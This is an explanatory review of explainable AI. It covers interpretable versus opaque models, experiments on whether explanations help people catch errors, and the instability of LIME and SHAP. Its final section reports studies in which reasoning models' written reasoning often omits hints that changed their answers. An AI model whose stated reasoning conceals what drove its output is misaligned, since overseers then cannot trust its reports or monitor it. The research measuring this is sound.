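Equal accuracy can also mean very little. In another of their datasets, police rearrested 11% of people for a violent crime. COMPAS, the simple formula and a model that predicted no rearrests were all right 89% of the time.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison between three opaque kinds of model and four readable ones. They used 1,044 records of Portuguese school students to predict who would fail, and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best opaque model was right 89% of the time and the best readable one 88%.

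But a county that can inspect only a quarter of its houses cares most about the quarter that the model ranks highest. Within that quarter, 85% of the best opaque model's choices were correct, against 78% for the best readable model, so using the readable model would mean seven more wasted visits in every 100. The school could tutor only a quarter of its students, and there both kinds of model scored 77%.

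Bell and colleagues also questioned the assumption that readable models are easier to understand. They asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average, participants did no better with the readable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree, a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, picked the input at the top as the most important. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, and some misunderstood the second task, so an auditor with a month to study a model might do much better, though a judge with a full list of cases might not.

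Buijsman cites this study and three others that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. One of the three is by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), whom Babic and colleagues cite for the point that an equally good simple model may not always exist.

Recent work also finds that readable models usually perform only slightly worse than opaque ones, though the gap varies with the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable. The network beat ordinary readable models on nearly every dataset and matched opaque models on some, but did worse than a leading opaque model on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable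 methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports scores of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It favours keeping the opaque model and adding explanations, because on its datasets the explanations recovered most of what the readable model would have shown. But while developing their tests, the researchers caught a coding mistake that had reversed every LIME explanation. Rudin warns about this kind of problem, since staff who add an explanation to an opaque model have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

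The old belief in a steep trade-off between accuracy and explainability persists. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes the two as generally moving in opposite directions. Rudin illustrates this belief with a chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that was not based on data. She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from interpreting the models, finding faults in the data and trying again.

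Rudin offers a conjecture about why accurate simple models exist. When many different methods do about equally well on a dataset, the set of nearly best models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and so probably includes a simple one. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular person, so a defendant might reasonably ask why the experts chose one that flags him.

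She suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. The law would rule out COMPAS if courts had the three rules, but it would still allow the opaque model for house inspections. Her weaker proposal, to make sellers of opaque models report how accurate readable ones are, would be more useful for inspections. County officials could then decide whether seven visits in every 100 are worth giving up a model they can read.

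### Images and free text

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful inputs such as age and income. A photograph is made of pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels will identify a bird. She describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those in sparrow pictures it has stored. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

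The user can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine its answer. But the network also learned what counts as a resemblance, and the user has to take that on trust.

Simple models are even harder to use on free text. A points table can't summarize 400 pages of witness statements for a court, for example. Rudin wrote before today's language models existed. Babic and colleagues support readable models where they work, but doubt that developers can or would want to replace large models of text and images with simple ones.

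### Readable and still unfair

A readable model works well for people who want to check correctness, because they can find a wrong entry or a dangerous rule like the one about asthma. It does less to make a system match their values. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* reports that the CORELS lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. People could at least see which rules produced the difference and argue about them.

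Simplicity can cause unfairness. The bail tool treats a man who fled the same as one who missed court because his bus broke down, while a more complex model might distinguish them. In *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability in machine learning*, Agarwal proves that, under one formal definition of simplicity, for any simple model there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. But the proof doesn't help a court judge whether the complex model a company is selling is fairer or more accurate.

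If the court publishes the table, the defendant gains some control because he can read it and plan around it. But a company could keep even three rules secret, and Rudin admits that it would struggle to make money from rules anyone could copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Even then, her models predict outcomes without identifying causes, so the young man can see from the table that his age counts, but not why it should.

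### Giving reasons for the decision

According to Babic and colleagues, the philosopher Robbins thinks people should ask for an explanation of the decision rather than of the doctor or system that made it. For example, a surgeon can justify removing a mole by pointing to a biopsy, even if an opaque program first flagged the mole.

Suppose a bank explains every refusal so that an inspector can check whether the reasons were acceptable. To do this, the inspector needs to know which reasons are acceptable. But if people have already worked that out, Robbins argues, "there is no need to use ML in the first place", because they could write the rules themselves.

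Babic and colleagues reply with the example of a law school that admits students only on their college grades and an entrance test. The school may be sure that nothing else should count and still need data to find which combination of the two selects the most talented applicants. This is a fair reply, but people can read a formula with two inputs, so the example gives the school a reason to use machine learning without giving it a reason to use an opaque model.

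People don't need a complete list of good reasons to recognise a bad one, though the catch also assumes they do. The doctors who explained the asthma rule had no such list, but they knew enough about asthma to see what was wrong. An explanation can be useful to such people even if they could never have written the rules themselves.

### Keeping the output away from the decision

Buijsman draws on Robbins's idea to advise institutions on design. They should avoid opaque systems whose output is almost the decision itself, such as a flag that a judge should detain someone. They can still use opaque systems for work that leaves a person able to explain the decision without mentioning the system.

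One example is a system for patients who may have sepsis. It suggests hypotheses for doctors to consider and tests that would reduce their uncertainty, but it doesn't diagnose the patients. The doctors order the tests, read the results and decide. They can explain the diagnosis entirely by the results, which they already know how to interpret. But they can't explain why the system suggested one test and not another, and if it never suggests the right test, they may not think of it. Buijsman accepts that the arrangement depends on doctors keeping their skill at choosing tests.

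In breast screening, two radiologists normally examine each scan. A Swedish trial replaced one of them with an AI system working independently. If either the radiologist or the system flagged a scan, the woman went to hospital for more tests. This saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers. Hospital staff made the diagnosis and could explain it using the results of those tests. But if only the system had flagged her scan, nobody could tell the woman why she had to come back. Buijsman concedes that calling someone back is itself a high-stakes decision, since false alarms can have serious consequences.

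The last example is a health insurer whose system gives each claim a score. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and checks some of them to make sure the system stays accurate. An employee examines every other claim without help from the system and pays many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it, while people whose claims are paid have nothing to dispute.

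These designs do well on correctness and control, because a person independently reviews the evidence and answers for the result. They do less well on values, because the system still determines whose claims are examined more closely. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 valid claims. The system pays 800 from one group and 500 from the other, and employees examine the rest and wrongly reject 10% of them. The first group loses 20 valid claims and the second loses 50. Employees give every rejected claimant an honest explanation, but none mentions the system that caused the difference. The insurer would find the difference only by comparing the groups.

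The employees are also not fully independent of the system. The insurer presents these claims to them as complicated cases that need human attention, but they may guess that the system was uncertain about them. A judge who heard only the defendants that a tool had not released would likewise know that the tool was uncertain about releasing each one, even if the court hid the scores.

### Justifying the system as a whole

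An institution that uses an opaque system in its decisions can still defend the system publicly through "design publicity", which Michele Loi and colleagues proposed in 2021. As Buijsman describes it, the institution publishes the system's goals, how developers made those goals measurable, and how well the system meets them. It can also publish the system's biases and the record of human oversight, but it doesn't have to explain how the system works internally.

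For the bail tool, the court might announce that it wants to stop defendants from fleeing, that the tool predicts missed hearings, and that it was right about 850 of 1,000 past defendants. A resident could object that a man who missed his hearing because his bus broke down hasn't fled. That objection challenges the decision to treat missed hearings as flight, a choice about values that an explanation of one score might never reveal. Voters could also ask who approved the choice, which gives them some of the control that Lazar thinks they should have.

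Publishing all this would do little to help the young man if the clerk had entered another man's missed court date in his record. The accuracy figure is the same for every defendant, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Babic and colleagues want justifications that can apply to individual cases. They imagine a hospital that uses an opaque system to rank 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the rest are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is 57th. To justify his place, the hospital would have to consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would probably live afterwards. It might also hold that race must never count. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how the hospital could justify this ranking. Staff could reach the same conclusion without knowing anything about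 how the system works.

A full explanation wouldn't be enough to make an algorithm trustworthy. The same paper describes a formula for allocating organs that is simple and public, so everyone could understand it. The formula uses sensible medical factors, but nobody should trust it, because it also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

They don't think computers should write the justifications, because choosing between moral principles is a job for people. They would not require a justification for every automated decision either, but for some decisions people could apply for one, much as they now apply for an appeal. Having to write a justification might make an institution stop and think, but it might also produce what they call an "opiate for the masses", a soothing story that persuades people to accept whatever the system did.

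Justifications work best when the system has done something indefensible, as in Tom's case, but many decisions are closer. Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can usually have more than one justification, and in a close case there may be good reasons for either result. A hospital that could defend putting a patient 50th could probably defend putting him 57th, so its reasons wouldn't reveal that the system had misread his file. Similarly, if the bail judge justified detaining the young man by his age and pending charge, the young man might never learn that another man's missed court date had put him over the limit.

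## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

If the court shows the judge a points table that includes another man's missed court date, she can notice the mistake. The arguments that explanations let people check a system and keep them in control both depend on her noticing it. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments. On average, explanations have made people's decisions only slightly more accurate, and researchers disagree about why.

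### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, people judge a set of cases with known answers. Some decide alone, some see a system's output, and some see the output with an explanation. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a popular task based on 1,600 short reviews of Chicago hotels. Half are genuine, and people who had seen only each hotel's name and website invented the other half. In an earlier study, people trying to spot the fakes were right at most 62% of the time, while a simple model was right about 87%.

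If people who see a system's output with an explanation do better than people working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the output. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who saw only the output.

People's accuracy doesn't show whether they caught the system's errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 60 of its 80 right outputs and reject 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 70 cases right. With explanations, they accept 70 of the right outputs but reject only 5 of the wrong ones, so they get 75 cases right even though they catch half as many errors.

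Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, therefore measure overreliance separately, as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept. In the example, this share rises from 50% to 75%. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone who accepts every output of a good system will score well without relying on it appropriately.

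Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide first and then show them the system's answer. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, explains the two measures this makes possible:

Reliance on the system = times a person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the system was right

Self-reliance = times a person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right and the system was wrong

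A person who relies appropriately scores close to 1 on both.

To combine experiments with different tasks, researchers convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small studies. If s is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that one group scored about 5 points higher. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

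### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles. It compared people who saw explanations with people who had no help, and with people who saw an unexplained output. The first comparison covered 4,589 participants and the second covered 7,706.

| Explained AI compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
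| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Unexplained AI, all explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Unexplained AI, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Unexplained AI, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Unexplained AI, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit came from the system's output. If scores vary by 10 points, the explanation added less than 1 point. Feature attributions did best, but the differences between types of explanation were small enough to be due to chance.

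Gains were larger in weaker studies. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear random assignment or dropping many participants from the analysis. The effect of explanations, compared with unexplained AI, was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so explanations may have added nothing.

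Haag's figures measure accuracy, so they can't show whether people caught more errors or just accepted more correct answers. They also mostly cover post hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about models that people can read directly, such as the bail tool.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did worse (g = −0.23), although it did better than people alone (g = 0.64). Whether the AI's output came with explanations made no significant difference.

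Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than whether the AI gave explanations. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (an effect size of 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with a system that was right 73% of the time on each. People judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the system, which was still worse than the system alone. They identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system. They advise researchers to spend less time on explanations and more on how people and systems divide the work.

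Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included experiments that gave participants the right answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when a system's explanations suggest it is wrong. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both, g was 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

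Both figures use Vaccaro's harder test, so −0.31 doesn't mean that explanations made people do worse than unexplained outputs would have. The comparison is also only correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or differed in some other way. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

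Feedback would be hard to provide in a bail court. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Bail judges get feedback months late or, for the defendants they detain, not at all.

### Ignoring a good system and trusting a better one

Schemmer and colleagues ran the hotel-review experiment in which people did slightly worse with advice than without it. Buijsman reports that participants made their own choice before seeing the system's, and earned extra money for each correct answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

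Underreliance alone can't explain that result. The system was 30.5 points more accurate than people working alone. If people had switched to the system's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, they would have closed 28% of that gap and gained about 8.5 points. They did slightly worse instead, so they must have switched in the wrong cases, unless the reviews they saw were unusually hard for the system or the people tested with advice differed in ability from those tested without it.

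People also adjust too little when a system's accuracy changes. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a system in 81% of cases when told it was 95% accurate, and in 75% when told it was 60% accurate. Some saw halfway through that it had been right only 55% of the time, and they still agreed with it in about 75% of cases afterwards. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since people would have given many of the same answers anyway.

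A more accurate system can make people careless. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which an international test had already measured. Some recruiters had a system that was right about 85% of the time, and others had one that was right about 75%. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters which system they had and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

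Recruiters with the worse system spent longer on each application and did better than those with the good one. The difference in performance was statistically significant on a 10-point scale that accounted for their confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either system also did better than those with none, a result people often leave out when they retell the study. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that says recruiters with the good system did worse than those with no AI.

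Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people weigh the effort of checking against the chance that the system is wrong. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1, and careful work always produces the right answer but subtracts 0.2 for effort. With the 75% system, following the advice is worth 0.75 on average and doing the work is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter does the work and gets every case right. With the 85% system, following the advice is worth 0.85 on average, so she follows it and gets 15% of cases wrong.

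In the model, explanations could help by reducing the effort of checking, though Dell'Acqua didn't test this. If an explanation cut that effort to 0.1, checking the better system would be worth 0.9, and the recruiter would start checking again.

### Making errors cheaper to find

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by having 731 people solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

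On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a line took much less effort than solving the maze. When the AI gave its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted its mistakes about as often as with no explanation. They had to trace each step on the maze themselves, so the written route saved them little work.

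The researchers also made the mistakes more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue from this that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage.

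Motivation doesn't help if people can't check the answer. Johnson asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI but no explanation. Some heard that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus. Others heard that it was mild and that they could lose only £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each case but followed wrong advice more often. In the maze task, extra effort would eventually reveal the right exit, but these participants could look at an ambiguous picture for longer and only become less sure of themselves. Johnson suggests that under pressure they then deferred to the AI.

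### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which may help people follow the argument or just make a wrong answer more persuasive. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped students answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. Students got 48.5% right when they saw only its answers and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations, compared with 60% for the model alone.

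Students who saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only answers. They also accepted 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5%. Because 60% of the model's answers were correct, accepting more correct answers raised students' accuracy by 16 points, while correcting more errors raised it by 8. Two thirds of the gain therefore came from following the model when it was right, and students who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

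The same researchers found no such gain on visual puzzles where people chose the missing piece of a pattern. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller study, 27 students solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation next left their accuracy about the same but made them more confident.

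Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a picture. The maze experiment is consistent with this, since directions in words didn't help there either. But the logic and puzzle experiments used different models as well as different tasks, and each group had only 20 students, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

Other studies of language models have had less encouraging results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained a contradiction, which a reader can notice without knowing the right answer.

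People may also become more critical when they check the evidence than when they read the model's account of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used a model's explanations more tended to say they relied on the model more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the model less. Looking at the evidence may not have caused this caution, since sceptical people may be more likely to look at it.

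### Why the effects are so small

These results suggest that institutions shouldn't count on explanations to help people catch errors, but they don't show that explanations never help. Haag's average is near zero, so a court or bank that adds feature attributions to a screen has little reason to expect better decisions. That average can still include some explanations that help and others that do harm, and explanations did help with the large mazes and the logic questions.

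Another reading is that the explanations in these experiments never gave people much understanding, often because people hardly read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which students would drop out of university, and hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The hidden instruction may have been easier to miss because the AI agreed with participants' first choice in that case, and people generally took longer when it disagreed.

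Sometimes an explanation doesn't contain the information even a careful reader would need to catch an error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a hotel-review experiment and separated two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too rarely overall and the other from failing to tell which advice to follow. People who learned the system's accuracy were better at telling good advice from bad than people who saw the influential words highlighted. The highlighting didn't show how often the system was right. Berger and colleagues cite an argument that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the right answer from the information on the screen.

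This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but if every failure is taken to show that the explanation wasn't a real one, no result could ever count against explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people's understanding separately, for instance by asking them to predict how a change in the inputs would change the output, before looking at their decisions.

The account based on checking effort is more specific. It predicts that explanations should help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task alone and people have some reason to check. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola applies this to government, arguing that officials may still defer to a system if its explanations take too long to verify during a working day. The article cites a Stanford analysis for this and adds no new experimental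 evidence.

This account fits the experiments best, but an explanation that is easy to check isn't enough by itself. It also has to contain something that looks wrong when the output is wrong. The highlighted route did, because it was a complete solution to the maze, and a wrong solution had to cross a wall. A feature attribution for a loan or bail decision isn't a complete solution, so it can list sensible factors with sensible weights even when the prediction is bad. The list may also fail to describe what the system did.

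An explanation should therefore help the bail judge catch a wrong entry, which she can check against the court record in a minute. But if the entries are correct and the tool is wrong about whether this defendant will return to court, she can read every line of the points table without finding a mistake.

### Volunteers, judges and doctors

Most of the people in these experiments were beginners at the task. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices. The maze participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, usually with no bonus, and none of their mistakes hurt anyone. By contrast, a judge has years of experience, a case file and lawyers on both sides who may point out what she has missed. She also has a crowded hearing schedule and may have to defend her decision later.

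The effect of these differences is unclear. The bird experiment suggests that people who know a task well are better at overruling a system, and recruiters with more experience gained the most from the weaker system. But with the better systems, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones because they overruled advice they should have followed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between kinds of participant, though they compared people across studies that differed in many other ways.

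Participants in experiments also see far more errors than they would at work. The system was wrong in 20% of the mazes and 40% of the logic questions, so its errors regularly reminded participants to stay alert. A doctor whose system is wrong once in 200 cases might go weeks without seeing it fail. Experiments therefore can't replace studies of professionals at work, such as judges using risk scores. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check for errors.

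These experiments also test only people in the decision-maker's position. The hotel reviewers, recruiters and students knew nothing about the cases they judged except what was on the screen. The young man already knows whether he missed a court date, and he would have a much stronger reason to check the entry than someone earning 50 cents a maze.

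## Do explanations show what the system did and whether it was wrong?

The young man can spot the other man's missed court date only if his explanation lists what the tool actually counted. The points table lists this, but a post hoc explanation of an opaque model, or a language model's written reasoning, may leave out what produced the output. Even an accurate explanation may not show him whether the decision was wrong.

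### How LIME explains one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single output of any model without looking inside it. Suppose a woman asks a bank for 5,000 euros and its model gives her application a score of 0.5. LIME runs altered copies of the application through the model and gives the closest copies the most weight. The weight of each copy is

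π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here z is a copy, D is its distance from her application, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, which somebody has to choose. To match the model's scores f, LIME picks the simple formula g, usually with only a few inputs, that has the smallest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

so errors on nearby copies count most. The applicant sees the numbers in g.

Those numbers can depend heavily on the width. Suppose the copies differ only in the size of the loan, and the model scores loans of 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 euros at 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. With a width of 1,000 euros, copies 1,000 euros away get a weight of 0.37 and copies 2,000 euros away get 0.02. The best straight line then rises by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 euros. With a width of 2,000 euros, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, and the line falls by about 0.06. Depending on the width it chose,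 the bank could use LIME to tell her that asking for more money helped her application or that it hurt.

This can happen with real models too. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that an input's effect can change from positive to negative as the width changes. *Regional Explanations* (2026) compared two slightly different widths on 1,000 German credit records and found that the results could differ greatly. The standard program sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, but Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* says there is no good way to find the best value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width, which makes the result steadier. But a very large width gives every copy nearly the same weight, so the formula describes the model's general behaviour more than its treatment of this applicant.

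LIME also changes each input separately when it creates its copies, so it may test the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The changes are random, so a second run may produce a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that no simple formula will be faithful if the model behaves erratically even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and reporting the result to the user.

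LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The researchers could confirm LIME's result by counting words in the training data, but a loan applicant can't see the bank's data.

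### When methods disagree

Many data scientists use several explanation methods on the same output and get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had experienced this. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

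The methods often disagree because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near the case, while SHAP divides the difference between the case's score and the average score among the features. If an applicant earns so much that a little more would make no difference, LIME may give her income almost no weight while SHAP gives it a lot, and both would be accurate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method depends on assumptions and that anyone who reports its results should state those assumptions.

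Disagreement between explanations matters most when an institution gives people only the top reason. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit-risk models. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but home ownership ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. Changing the model can also change the main reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP and found that models making the same prediction often had different main reasons for it.

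An explanation's ranking of inputs may be more stable than the numbers attached to them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a model's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced their exact ages with broad age bands. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, the class stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than repeat runs would normally produce. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. LIME's explanations varied so much between runs that in four of six comparisons the bands made no more difference than running it again. Some of the change in SHAP's figures was justified, because the model was also given different ages.

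A bank can't choose between explanations just by testing which is more faithful, because the tests can disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses two common tests. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs the explanation names and checks whether the score stays about the same. Comprehensiveness removes those inputs and checks whether the score drops.

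Imagine a model that scores an application at 0.9 for refusal. The applicant has past defaults, a low income and a steady job, and in this model a steady job partly makes up for defaults but not for a low income. One explanation blames the defaults and another blames the income:

| Inputs the model receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Defaults only | 0.85 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
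| Income and job, without defaults | 0.7 |
| Defaults and job, without income | 0.5 |

The first explanation does better on sufficiency, because the defaults alone keep the score at 0.85. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing the income lowers the score by 0.4, while removing the defaults lowers it by only 0.2. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test should depend on what the explanation is for. An applicant deciding what to change would probably care more about comprehensiveness.

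### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also tell people what they can and can't conclude from it. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

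Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions could be false, even though the bank's statement about the $14,000 was true. She can't check them without knowing more about the model.

The bank can examine the model and put what it finds on a card. Günther and colleagues made such a card for a simple model trained on German credit data. They advise the applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks. They add that the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant could change the result. A card like this would also show when the advice holds only within a range too narrow to be useful.

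Their second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to examine a heart disease model. For a 43-year-old patient, SHAP gives age a contribution of −0.22, and for a typical 53-year-old it gives zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would rate this patient as riskier if he were ten years older. But changing his age may also change the contributions of other inputs. If it lowered the contribution of chest pain during exercise by 0.30, the predicted risk would fall by 0.08, even though age's contribution rose by 0.22.

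The card guards against this mistake by showing how the prediction changes when only age changes, both for this patient and for 50 similar ones. If the results vary widely, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP figures as the effect of age. The bail tool doesn't have this problem, because being under 23 adds 2 points whatever else is in the file.

Cards would make it harder for a bank to give advice that is true but misleading. But the bank would write the card, so applicants would need someone independent to check it. A card also describes only how the model behaves, and a model can treat applicants in a stable and predictable way and still be wrong about whether they will repay.

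### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

To test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering mention such hints significantly more often than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

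These acknowledgment rates depend on how researchers run the test and score the text. *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier test by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model. Even within a single test, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged the hint in 81.0% of cases when an AI judge scored the text and in 71.9% under a second scoring method.

People who see only the model's final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model and searched for references to it in both the reasoning and the answer:

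| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

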